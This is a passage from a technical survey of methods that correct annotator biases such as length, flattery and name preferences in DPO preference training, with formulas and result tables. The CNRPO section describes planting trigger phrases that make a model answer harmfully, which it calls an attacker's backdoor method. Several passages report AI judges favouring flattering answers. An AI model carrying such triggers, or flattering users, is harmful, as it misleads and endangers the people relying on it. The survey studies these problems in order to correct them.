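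The researchers then made flips more common in pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to quality. When the features had skewed distributions, these flips turned the weights in the wrong direction. The table gives the angle of this error in degrees. A model fitted to the correct labels had an angle of 9 degrees. The "flip likelihood" is the same loss as UDPO.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flip likelihood | Reliability weighting |
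|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 20% | 24 | 24 | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| 30% | 37 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 36 |
| 40% | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 59 |

cDPO and rDPO made no difference to the direction. The flip likelihood and reliability weighting improved it by a degree or two, and at 40% nothing helped. These results are arguably generous, since the researchers tuned every method on correctly labelled pairs, which developers with a biased dataset may not have. The flips also reversed whichever response was better, so they didn't consistently favour one feature as annotators who like long answers would.

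Luo and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which labels flip exactly where the true preference and a biased one disagree. Every clear label then matches the biased preference, so DPO learns that preference. Reliability weighting starts from the DPO policy and looks for labels that contradict it, so its result stays close to the biased preference.

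## Can a known bias be corrected in the training objective?

If developers know that annotators favour length, or some other feature they can describe, they can build that bias into the loss. The policy then no longer has to fit the part of the annotators' choices that the bias explains. Corrections for random label errors don't include the direction of the bias.

### A price per token

Park and colleagues, who first measured how much DPO lengthens answers, also proposed a correction for it. They charge the policy α for every token it writes, so that the goal of training becomes to maximise

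average reward − α · average length − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, except that the reward gains an extra term, α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Write u for DPO's margin between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss for length-regularised DPO (R-DPO) is

L = −log σ( u + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 50 tokens longer and 73% of annotators pick it. To fit these votes, the expression inside σ must equal 1. In DPO, this means u = 1, so the policy learns to prefer the longer answer. With α = 0.02, the length term contributes 50 × 0.02 = 1, so u = 0 and the policy learns no preference. But α has to match the annotators' length bias at every length difference. If 73% also pick the longer answer when it is 200 tokens longer, the length term contributes 4, so u = −3 and the policy learns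 a strong preference for the shorter answer.

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries with the same small Pythia model as before. It brought answer lengths much closer to those of the model before DPO. At a given β, R-DPO did not significantly change the win rate as judged by GPT-4, but it let them use a low β without getting very long answers. The win rate was then almost 20% higher on HH-RLHF and almost 15% higher on the summaries than in ordinary DPO runs at a high β with answers of similar length.

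### Counting fewer tokens

Other researchers attribute length bias to DPO's objective as well as to the labels. The log ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number of tokens to the DPO margin.

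Suppose the policy has raised the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.02 and lowered that of each token in the rejected one by 0.01. With β = 0.1, DPO's margin is 0.7 if the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, but 0.5 if the lengths are swapped. SamPO's margin is 0.3 in both cases. DPO's gradient gives less weight to pairs with larger margins, so it isn't obvious that the larger margin makes DPO's answers longer. The extra tokens may matter more, because each one adds its own term to the gradient.

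To show the effect, Lu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was always shorter. DPO averaged 40.6% on five benchmarks, and SamPO averaged 49.7%. On the full dataset the difference was small, 52.0% against 52.8%. SamPO shortened the average answer on HH-RLHF from 250 tokens to 113, but lengthened the average Reddit summary from 54 to 70.

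Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keep all the tokens but give less weight to the excess. If the shorter response has ℓ tokens, their method, LD-DPO, replaces the log-probability of the longer one with

(sum over its first ℓ tokens) + α · (sum over the remaining tokens),

where α is now a number between 0 and 1. LD-DPO is the same as DPO at α = 1, and it ignores everything past the shorter response's length at α = 0. The best value was 0.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and 0.3 for an older Llama 2 model. Ignoring the excess completely did worse, presumably because some of it was useful.

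Liu and colleagues compared the methods on six models. On AlpacaEval 2, LD-DPO gave answers 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's and had the highest length-corrected win rate for every model. For the Llama 3 chat model, its rate was 44.0%, against 41.1% for R-DPO, 40.8% for SamPO and 40.2% for DPO. The comparison probably favours LD-DPO, because the researchers tried ten values of its α but report only one value of R-DPO's α. LD-DPO's answers were also shorter than the starting model's in all six cases, and we can't tell from token counts whether that is a successful correction or an overcorrection.

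SamPO and LD-DPO change how much each token counts, but they don't include the annotators' taste for length in the model of the votes. If annotators prefer the padded exercise answer to the ten-word one, LD-DPO with α = 0 compares the short answer with the first ten words of the padded one. Training still makes those first ten words more likely, and they may already be the start of a wordy answer.

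### Learning the size of the bias

R-DPO's length term has the right form for correcting biased votes, but developers have to guess its size, and it works only for length. Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), from Ferrara and colleagues, removes both restrictions. Developers declare a feature, and training estimates how strongly annotators favour it. The method uses their voting model, in which annotator k adds a personal bias θ_k to the reward of any response with the feature. The loss is

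L = −log σ(u + b_k), with b_k = θ_k (δ_w − δ_l),

where δ_w and δ_l record whether the chosen and rejected responses have the feature (1) or not (0). Training fits the policy and the biases together, and developers discard the biases afterwards. R-DPO is the special case in which δ is the number of tokens and θ is fixed at α for everyone.

The gradient weights each pair by σ(−u − b_k), whereas DPO weights it by σ(−u). Suppose an annotator has a bias of 1 towards lists and training has just begun, so u = 0. If the annotator picks the response with a list, the weight is σ(−1) = 0.27, because the bias explains much of the choice. If they pick the one without, the weight is σ(1) = 0.73. When both responses have lists or neither does, the weight is 0.5, as in DPO.

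The votes can't determine how much of a shared preference is bias, so in principle the policy could absorb the whole preference and leave the bias parameters at zero on average. Ferrara and colleagues prevent this in practice by giving the bias parameters a much higher learning rate than the policy, so that those parameters take up the shared preference first. If the shared preference is 1 and the bias parameter moves nine times as fast as the policy's own preference, simple gradient descent leaves the bias parameter at 0.9 and the policy's preference at 0.1. At β = 0.1, even that remainder nearly triples the odds of a response with the preferred feature.

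This dependence on speed appeared in training with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. At the recommended learning rate, BA-DPO removed 93% of the shift that DPO caused in one feature and 84% in another. At four times that rate, it removed 72% and 55%, although the estimated bias barely changed.

Speed also explains why giving each annotator a separate θ_k fails. Only that person's votes update their θ_k, so the average bias grows slowly. With 227 annotators, this version removed only 17% of the lengthening that DPO caused, and it did no better with votes assigned to annotators at random. Two other versions work better. The pooled version has one θ for everyone and needs no annotator identities. The shared-mean version gives each annotator a common average plus a personal deviation, and every vote on a pair that differs in the feature updates the average.

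### Planted name preferences

To test a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses, using first names that American audit studies associate with women or men and with black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the pairs. On average, they had a bias of about 1 towards women's names and about 1 towards black-coded names, though a third of them favoured white-coded names. Before preference training, the model was close to balanced on both gender and race.

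The researchers measured how often each policy would sign with such a name by adding up the probabilities it gave to 89 names. They also sampled signatures. The table gives both measurements for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Policy | Women's names, by probability | Black-coded names, by probability | Women's names, sampled | Black-coded names, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 52% | 61% | 79% |
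| DPO | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 55% | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 54% | 60% | 69% | 91% |

Measured by probability, BA-DPO removed 81% to 91% of DPO's shift here, and 93% to 95% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its policies moved about two-thirds as far from the reference policy as DPO's did. With the signatures removed, a reward model rated their answers about as highly as DPO's.

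These results show BA-DPO under the most favourable conditions, since the simulated annotators followed the voting model it assumes. The correction also looks weaker in the sampled signatures, which are what users would see. The pooled version removed about two-thirds of the shift towards women's names in those signatures, and less than half of the shift towards black-coded names. Ferrara and colleagues prefer the probabilities because the sampling settings distort the rates. Many black-coded names begin with the same few word fragments, so a setting that discards unlikely options keeps them, and even the balanced starting model signed mostly with such names. That is a good reason to compare training methods using probabilities, but a developer who wants balanced signatures would have to fix the sampling as well.

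The pooled version of BA-DPO and the version with personal deviations gave nearly the same policy. A policy's input doesn't identify the annotator, so it can't express differences between annotators. The personal deviations were useful for describing the annotators. The estimated biases correlated at 0.95 or higher with the planted ones. They also predicted held-out votes as well as the true biases did, while the pooled version was no better than chance for the group with the opposite bias on black-coded names.

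Developers have to declare every relevant feature. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender of the name, the policy still signed with black-coded names 99% of the time. BA-DPO also removed only 28% of the gender shift, down from 89%. The policy had settled on the names of black women, so its undeclared preference for black-coded names brought back the declared preference for women's names.

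An offset can also repair a policy that has already learned a bias. The researchers took the DPO policy's own signed answers and made copies that differed only in the name. They then trained on each pair in both orders, with a fixed offset b and no human labels. The loss for the two orders is

−log σ(u + b) − log σ(−u − b),

which is smallest at u = −b, so the policy learns to move away from the favoured name by exactly b. The offset that should have produced an even split left both rates at about 75% after 1,000 steps. With a larger offset, calibrated on one run, three policies averaged 50% for women's names and 47% for black-coded ones, and answer length and quality scores hardly changed. But in the one run for which they report samples, 69% of the signatures still had a black woman's name.

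### Length bias in real votes

MultiPref is a public dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 pairs of responses, with four judgments per pair. Excluding ties, it has 30,847 votes. Ferrara and colleagues count a response as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. About 59% of the votes were on pairs with a long response, and the long response won 73% of those votes.

Length has no target rate, so the researchers also measured a held-out gap, which is how often a policy's implicit reward agreed with held-out votes when one response was long, minus how often it agreed when the responses had similar lengths. The gap is positive for a policy that has learned the annotators' preference for length, because that preference helps it match the votes when one response is long. R-DPO used α = 0.005 here.

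| Model and method | Average tokens | Lengthening removed | Held-out gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before preference training | 289 | – | – |
| 0.5B, DPO | 385 | 0% | +12.6 |
| 0.5B, BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 45% | +1.9 |
| 0.5B, BA-DPO, shared mean | 335 | 51% | +0.1 |
| 0.5B, R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −4.0 |
| 0.5B, SamPO | 421 | −38% | +8.8 |
| 8B, before preference training | 310 | – | – |
| 8B, DPO | 378 | 0% | +9.5 |
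| 8B, BA-DPO, pooled | 344 | 50% | +3.4 |
| 8B, BA-DPO, shared mean | 347 | 46% | +4.6 |
| 8B, R-DPO | 317 | 89% | −3.8 |
| 8B, SamPO | 383 | −7% | +6.1 |

SamPO produced longer answers than DPO, as it had on Reddit summaries, and removed only about a third of the gap. Group-DRO, a method that trains for the worst-off group of annotators, changed almost nothing. R-DPO shortened answers the most, but its gap became negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as an inverted bias.

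A negative gap alone doesn't prove that R-DPO overcorrected, because the held-out votes are biased too. Suppose one response is better by 1, so that 73% of annotators choose it when lengths are similar. If annotators also have a length bias of 1, 88% choose the better response when it is longer and 50% when it is shorter, or 69% on average if both cases are equally common. A policy that always recognised the better response would then have a gap of −4 points. But in a run with the smaller model, R-DPO's policy agreed with only 47% of the votes on pairs that differed in length. A policy that ignored length should agree with at least half, so R-DPO probably did overcorrect.

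A smaller α might have avoided this. At α = 0.02, the policy collapsed to 138-token answers and used more Markdown, and nobody tried values below 0.005. The comparison shows the advantage of estimating the size of the correction, but it doesn't rule out that R-DPO could match BA-DPO.

The source of the remaining half of the lengthening under BA-DPO is also unclear. Some of it may be useful detail, since the estimated bias in the smaller model was about 0.8, lower than the 0.99 that would result from treating every win of the longer response as bias. Some may be bias that the method missed, since it treats a response 1.5 times as long as the other the same as one five times as long and makes no correction for smaller differences.

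In the smaller model, the corrected policies agreed with only about 52% of the held-out votes, whether or not the responses differed in length. DPO's policy also agreed with 52% when the lengths were similar, so most of its ability to predict the annotators' votes came from length. Individual votes are hard to predict because people disagree, but these results still suggest that the policies learned little about the annotators' preferences beyond length.

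Quality scores can't show whether BA-DPO shortened answers by the right amount. For names, the researchers removed the signatures before scoring, but they can't remove an answer's length without changing its content. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reward model ranked the methods almost exactly in order of length, from 4.9 for the starting model to 5.7 for R-DPO, 6.1 for BA-DPO, 6.5 for DPO and 6.7 for SamPO. BA-DPO may have scored lower than DPO because it lost some quality, or just because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, though, since R-DPO's answers were only 8 tokens longer than the starting model's and scored 0.9 higher.

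When the declared bias was Markdown formatting instead of length, BA-DPO reduced the gap from 6.6 points to almost zero in the smaller model and halved it in the larger one. DPO had barely increased the amount of Markdown in the answers, so BA-DPO had little visible change to correct.

### Learning a bias from examples

BA-DPO needs a feature that software can measure in a response. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, instead use a small extra dataset for each bias, with examples in which that bias is unusually strong. Their method, content-aware noise-resilient preference optimization (CNRPO), therefore also works for something like harmfulness.

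CNRPO first trains the model with DPO on these datasets, adding a different trigger phrase to the prompts for each bias. The model learns to write long answers after one phrase and harmful ones after another. This is how attackers plant a backdoor in a model, but here it gives developers a biased policy to compare with, without training a separate model. The same model then trains on the main dataset. Write h(x) for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, given prompt x, and t_i for the trigger phrase of bias i. The loss for one pair is

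−log σ( γ h_π(x) − β h_ref(x) + Σ_i α_i h_π(x + t_i) ).

With γ = β and no trigger terms, this is DPO. Each trigger term acts like the offset in BA-DPO. If the model prefers the chosen response more strongly when it is acting on a bias, the term is larger and the pair gets less weight. Training treats these terms as constants, so the policy can't lower the loss by becoming more biased when the trigger is present. One weakness is that the offset removes some of the signal about quality along with the bias, because about half of the pairs in the extra datasets were ordinary and the triggered model learns something about quality from them.

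Afzali and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on UltraFeedback with added length bias. With 30% biased data, CNRPO's answers averaged 363 tokens and had a 49% win rate against the model before preference training, compared with 407 tokens and 36% for DPO. So CNRPO avoided the damage DPO caused but didn't improve on the starting model. rDPO, the correction for random flips, had the highest win rate, 57%, but also the longest answers, at 450 tokens. GPT-4 judged the answers without correcting for length, so it isn't clear which method was better. In a test that combined length bias with flipped labels on harmful responses, CNRPO had the shortest answers and the lowest harmfulness score of the five methods.

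In these experiments, the researchers had planted the biases themselves and could easily give examples of them. Afzali and colleagues acknowledge that suitable examples may be expensive or unavailable in practice. The finished model may also still respond to the triggers, and few developers would want to release a model that becomes harmful after a certain phrase.

### Judging each vote

Horter and colleagues ask an AI judge how likely it is that a particular vote reflects an error of reasoning. They add a rationality parameter ρ to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of a vote is σ(ρ(r₁ − r₂)). When ρ is close to zero, the model treats the vote as nearly a coin flip and learns little from it. Developers usually keep ρ fixed, but here it depends on D, the judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen response is biased:

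ρ = σ( k(D₀ − D) ).

D₀ is the threshold above which votes lose most of their weight, and k sets how sharply this happens. With k = 10 and D₀ = 0.5, a vote with D = 0.2 gets ρ = 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets ρ = 0.05. Suppose three annotators say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and one says the opposite. If the judge correctly assigns D = 0.8 to the three wrong votes and D = 0.2 to the right one, the wrong votes start with a total weight of about 0.14 and the right one with 0.95. The method can therefore overrule a biased majority, which corrections for random errors can't do. It also keeps votes from annotators who recognized the bias and avoided it, because D depends on the response they chose.

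Horter and colleagues tested fine-tuning only with online reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model that they fitted with these weights. For offline training, the same parameter could multiply the margin in the DPO loss, but they didn't try this.

The main dataset has about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke reasoning errors, and simulated annotators gave three biased votes for every correct one. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model chose the right answer 42% of the time before this training, 2% after training with a fixed ρ, and 68% after training with a varying ρ. When there were as many correct votes as biased ones, accuracy was 48% with a fixed ρ and 83% with a varying ρ. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

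The method needs some correct answers as well as a judge. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its verdicts. They also used validation questions with known answers to choose k and D₀. The results depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. Compared with a fixed ρ, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. Flattery could therefore be hard to correct, because the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers far more often than people did.

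## Can added training pairs break the correlation?

BA-DPO and similar corrections change the loss and work only for features that developers can name or illustrate. Moya and colleagues keep the ordinary DPO loss and change the dataset. Their method, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, such as a plain answer and a padded version. It randomly labels one response in each pair as preferred. Length can't predict these labels, so a policy that relies on length does worse on the added pairs than one that ignores it.

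### How random labels shrink one weight

Suppose the policy gives the padded answer an implicit reward that is higher by m. The DPO loss is −log σ(m) if the random label favours the padded answer and −log σ(−m) if it favours the plain one. The average is

−½ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ],

which is smallest at m = 0. At m = 1, the two losses are 0.31 and 1.31. Their average is 0.81, while an indifferent policy has a loss of 0.69. A wrong guess costs the policy more than a right one gains it, so over many ties m shrinks towards zero.

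In a log-linear policy, m depends only on the weights of the spurious features, because the tied responses don't differ in quality. We can see the effect in the balance condition for DPO, Σw = (2/β)μ. Random labels make the average difference between chosen and rejected responses zero, so ties add nothing to μ. They do add to Σ, which describes the curvature of the loss (how steeply it rises as the weights move away from their best values), but only in the entries for spurious features. If ordinary pairs make up a share α of the data, the condition becomes

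(αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie) w = (2α/β) μ.

In the earlier example with β = 1, chosen responses were better by 0.10 and longer by 0.06 on average. Now let half the data be ties, with the same average squared difference in length as the ordinary pairs. After dividing by α, we get

w_quality + 0.2 w_length = 0.20
0.2 w_quality + 2 w_length = 0.12.

The only change is the coefficient 2, which used to be 1. The weight on length falls from 0.083 to 0.041. The weight on quality rises from 0.183 to 0.192 because better responses tend to be longer, so the weight on length had included some of the effect of quality. On the training distribution, the policy's gain over the untrained one drops from 5.8 to 5.6 thousandths. After the association with length reverses, the gain is 3.2 thousandths instead of 0.8.

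Ties shrink the weight on length without ever removing it. With t ties per ordinary pair, and an average squared length difference of v between tied responses, the weight in this example is

w_length = 0.08 / (0.96 + tv).

Reducing the weight to a tenth takes 8.6 ties per ordinary pair if v = 1, but only 2.2 if tied responses differ twice as much in length (v = 4). Ties also can't overcorrect, as R-DPO can, because adding more only brings the weight closer to zero.

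Exact ties are hard to find. If tied responses also differ a little in quality, random labels somewhat reduce the policy's weight on quality too. With an average squared quality difference of 0.1 between tied responses, the weight on quality in the example falls from 0.192 to 0.174, and the weight on length is 0.043. This loss is acceptable as long as the differences in quality are small compared with those in length.

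### Choosing between hotels

Moya and colleagues tested ties in the hotel task, where DPO had learned to rely on features like building age and lobby size. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, in which these features correlated almost perfectly with a hotel's true value, and added enough ties to make up 30% of the data. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value. The team gave one, picked at random, the most impressive spurious features and the other the least impressive. For comparison, they tried the same number of low-contrast ties, in which the spurious features correlated with value as usual and so differed little between the two hotels.

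| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |

The high-contrast ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by over 22 points without lowering it on the training distribution. The gain can't come from extra data alone, because adding the same number of low-contrast ties helped much less.

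With high-contrast ties, accuracy was higher when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. A policy that still relies slightly on spurious features could produce this pattern. Under the reversed correlation, two hotels of similar value also have similar lobbies, so a slight preference for large lobbies rarely changes the choice. Without the correlation, a barely worse hotel may have a far larger lobby, and the same preference can make the policy choose it.

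In a second set of runs, training with only 10% ties (about 560 pairs) raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64.1% to about 75.5%, and training with 50% ties raised it to 86.4%. The small neural network that Moya and colleagues trained on hidden features also improved under a reversed correlation, from about 25% to about 70%, when a quarter of its data were ties. Ties made little difference when that network had few training pairs, because random error was then the larger problem.

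### Who decides that two responses are equally good?

In the hotel task, the researchers knew each hotel's value because they had written the formula for it. With real responses, a person or a model has to judge whether two are equally good, and that judge may share the bias. A judge who likes long answers will call two responses equal when the longer one is somewhat worse. Random labels on this pair then train the policy to accept worse responses when they are longer.

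In the two-feature example, suppose that half the data are ties, as before, and that the tie judge accepts a loss of b units of quality for each extra unit of length.

| Judge's bias b | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.192 | 0.041 |
| 0.2 | 0.192 | 0.060 |
| 0.45 | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.119 |

At b = 0.45, adding ties leaves the weights unchanged. The policy trained on the ordinary pairs already trades quality for length at this rate (0.083/0.183), so it is indifferent between the two responses in each tie. Tie training therefore has almost no effect if the original annotators pick the ties by their usual standards, and it makes the policy worse if a judge with a stronger bias picks them.

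A judge with a weaker bias still helps. Developers could have careful annotators check a few hundred ties, even if they can't check the whole dataset as carefully. AI judges are riskier when the bias is towards flattery, since they tend to favour it and may rate a flattering answer as equal to a better one that doesn't flatter.

Developers can make the judgment easier by editing one response instead of comparing two unrelated ones, because they then need to check only that the edit left the quality unchanged. When the spurious features are unknown, Moya and colleagues suggest rewriting responses along several candidate dimensions, such as style and verbosity, or combining responses from different prompts. They acknowledge that building good ties automatically is still an open problem.

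Ties can also correct a preference for a feature that nobody has named, provided the tied responses differ in that feature. This is an advantage over BA-DPO, which requires developers to declare every relevant feature. In the test with signed answers, ties between copies signed with two randomly drawn names would have worked against both the gender and race preferences.

### Which ties are worth adding?

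If the policy already gives both responses in a tie the same implicit reward, training on that tie changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a policy on the ordinary pairs and use it to score a pool of candidate ties. They then restart training from the original starting point, using the ordinary pairs and the highest-scoring ties.

For log-linear policies, how much each tie would reduce the policy's reliance on spurious features can be calculated. The reduction depends on how strongly the tie pushes the weights and whether that push goes against the policy's current reliance, after the other weights have adjusted. Some ties increase the reliance instead. In simulations, the calculated effect had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

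That calculation requires the spurious features and the second derivatives of the loss, which are unknown or expensive to compute for a language model. A cheaper rule picks the ties with the largest margins m in either direction. If the spurious differences in the pool are normally distributed and vary together as they do in the ordinary data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

m · tanh(m/2).

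A tie with a margin of 1 is then worth nearly four times as much as one with a margin of 0.5, and over 90 times as much as one with a margin of 0.1.

The researchers tested this rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safe response was always the right choice, but it usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test. They made ties by removing all emojis from a copy of the safe response. The table gives accuracy under the reversed correlation with 500 added ties.

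| Task | 500 random ties | 500 largest-margin ties | Selected ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

Selecting ties thus reduced the number needed by 60% in one task and by a third in the other. The selection rule that takes little compute did about as well on the hotel task as estimating each tie's full effect, and better on the emoji task.

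These savings are in training, since developers still have to build the whole pool before choosing from it. The rule could also select the wrong pairs, because a large margin may mean either that the policy relies on a spurious feature or that one response really is better. The experiments didn't test this problem, since the edits in both tasks changed only the spurious features. If some rewrites also changed quality, the rule would tend to pick those, and labeling them at random would weaken the policy's preference for quality. *Selective Tie Learning* assumes a pool of reliable ties and leaves their construction to future work.

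### Ties already in the dataset

Some datasets already contain many ties. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) train models to recall facts from documents they have recently learned. For each question, the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one is the model's own answer. The aim is to suppress errors, but about two thirds of the rejected responses in one dataset, and 85% in another, agreed with the reference answer on the facts. Those pairs differ only in style, and training on them with DPO makes the model less likely to give correct answers in its own words.

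SD-DPO uses GPT-5 mini to judge whether the two responses in each pair agree on the facts. Pairs with a factual difference keep their labels. For pairs that differ only in style, the method swaps the chosen and rejected responses and multiplies the loss by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a factual difference.

With two pairs that have a factual difference and three style-only pairs, p = 0.4 and the weight is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. If the chosen and rejected responses differ in style by the same amount and in the same way in every pair, and that difference counts as one unit, the total push at the first training step is as follows.

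| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Push towards the reference style | Push towards correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels (DPO) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Removed | 2 | 2 |
| Random labels, on average | 2 | 2 |
| Swapped, with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

Removing the style-only pairs isn't enough, because the other pairs also differ in style and still push the policy toward one style. Random labels leave that push unchanged at first and counteract it only as the policy starts to prefer that style. Swapping cancels the push immediately.

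The cancellation is exact only if the style difference is the same in both groups. If it were 1.5 units in the factual pairs, a push of 3 − 2 = 1 would remain. Bringing the average difference to zero also doesn't quite remove the bias when style and quality are correlated. In the two-feature example, suppose half the data are ties whose labels exactly cancel the average difference in length. The weight on length is then −0.020, a small penalty on long answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the start of training and doesn't remove the effect of such correlations. They keep training short to limit the problem.

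The experiments compared SD-DPO with DPO on two benchmarks. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long stories, and the model had to answer them from memory. AToKE has questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year.

| Training | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| DPO | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| SD-DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

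The methods ranked in the same order on AToKE with two other base models. On QuALITY, SD-DPO averaged 58.6% over three runs, while SamPO, which corrects only for length, reached 57.3%. The QuALITY figures come from the best checkpoint of each run at the same learning rate.

It is less clear how much of the gain on QuALITY comes from swapping labels. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.8% when they dropped the style-only pairs instead of swapping their labels. But that run used a higher learning rate, at which full SD-DPO reached only 56.6%. Better evidence is that DPO without swapping never improved on the starting model by more than 0.6 points across nine combinations of filters and learning rates.

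Swapping also created a new problem because every reference answer ended with the same template. On most pairs, training made the model less likely to stop after answering, and in early runs it repeated itself up to the length limit. Leaving the end-of-response token out of the loss fixed most of this, but 14% of answers still ran to the limit at the end of training on QuALITY.

The judge in SD-DPO only has to compare facts, which is easier than judging overall quality, but its verdicts still depended heavily on the prompt. On the same multiple-choice pairs, it found a factual problem in about 11% of rejected responses when given only the two responses, and in about 33% when also given the source story and stricter instructions. For at least a fifth of the pairs, the choice of prompt therefore decided whether training reinforced or suppressed the model's answer. Mistakes also do more harm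 than in tie training. If the judge overlooks an error, the random labels in tie training make the policy indifferent to it on average, while SD-DPO trains the policy towards the wrong answer.

### Counterfactual pairs for reward models

Reward models can also learn from added pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, then paired this rewrite with the original chosen response, which was still labeled as chosen. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs and ordinary examples from Arena.

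The fine-tuned models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points respectively. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points.

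For list formatting, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. In the added pairs, the response with the feature is always labeled as worse. The training loss on these pairs keeps falling as the reward model penalizes the feature more heavily, whereas the loss on ties is lowest when the model scores both responses equally. Developers who use such pairs therefore need to know the bias's direction and approximate size.

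*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that combines ordered pairs with ties and doesn't require a list of spurious features. A language model first names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, which gives a pair with a known order. To make a tie, Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model learns to score them equally, whatever their length or style.

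These ties largely avoid the biased judge problem, because two answers to the wrong question are about equally useless no matter who compares them. They also offset side effects of the rewriting. If the clearer version of an answer is also longer, training on the ordered pair rewards both clarity and length, and the tie counteracts the reward for length. However, a neural network may learn to ignore length only when an answer is irrelevant and still reward it otherwise. A log-linear model with one fixed weight for length couldn't make this distinction.

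Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback to compare Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds responses from other prompts. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models that score one response at a time.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
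| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench comes mostly from safety, and Crome did worse on both kinds of chat question. RewardBench doesn't isolate spurious features, so these gains could come from judging quality better. reWordBench tests robustness more directly by making changes that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. In a version that compares two responses at once, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 of these changes.

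Srivastava and colleagues also tried other ways of making ties, and every kind improved on training with the ordered pairs alone. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while on reWordBench the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one. The researchers caution that even a simple paraphrase can accidentally change the content, so the two answers may not really be tied.

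For offline training, developers can use such a reward model to relabel the pairs they already have. They can also generate several responses to each prompt in advance and make a DPO pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested the selection step, but not the training, by having Crome and the ordinary reward model each pick the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better 45% of the time and the ordinary model's pick better 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. GPT-4's ratings may be biased towards some of the features that Crome is meant to ignore, so this comparison doesn't show whether Crome's picks were less padded or flattering.

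## Does an explicit reward model help?

When developers relabel pairs with a reward model, DPO uses only which response scored higher, so a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 3 become the same label. Reward model distillation, proposed by Fisch and colleagues, keeps the size of the gap. Developers fit a reward model r to the preference pairs, score both responses in each pair once, and train the policy to minimise

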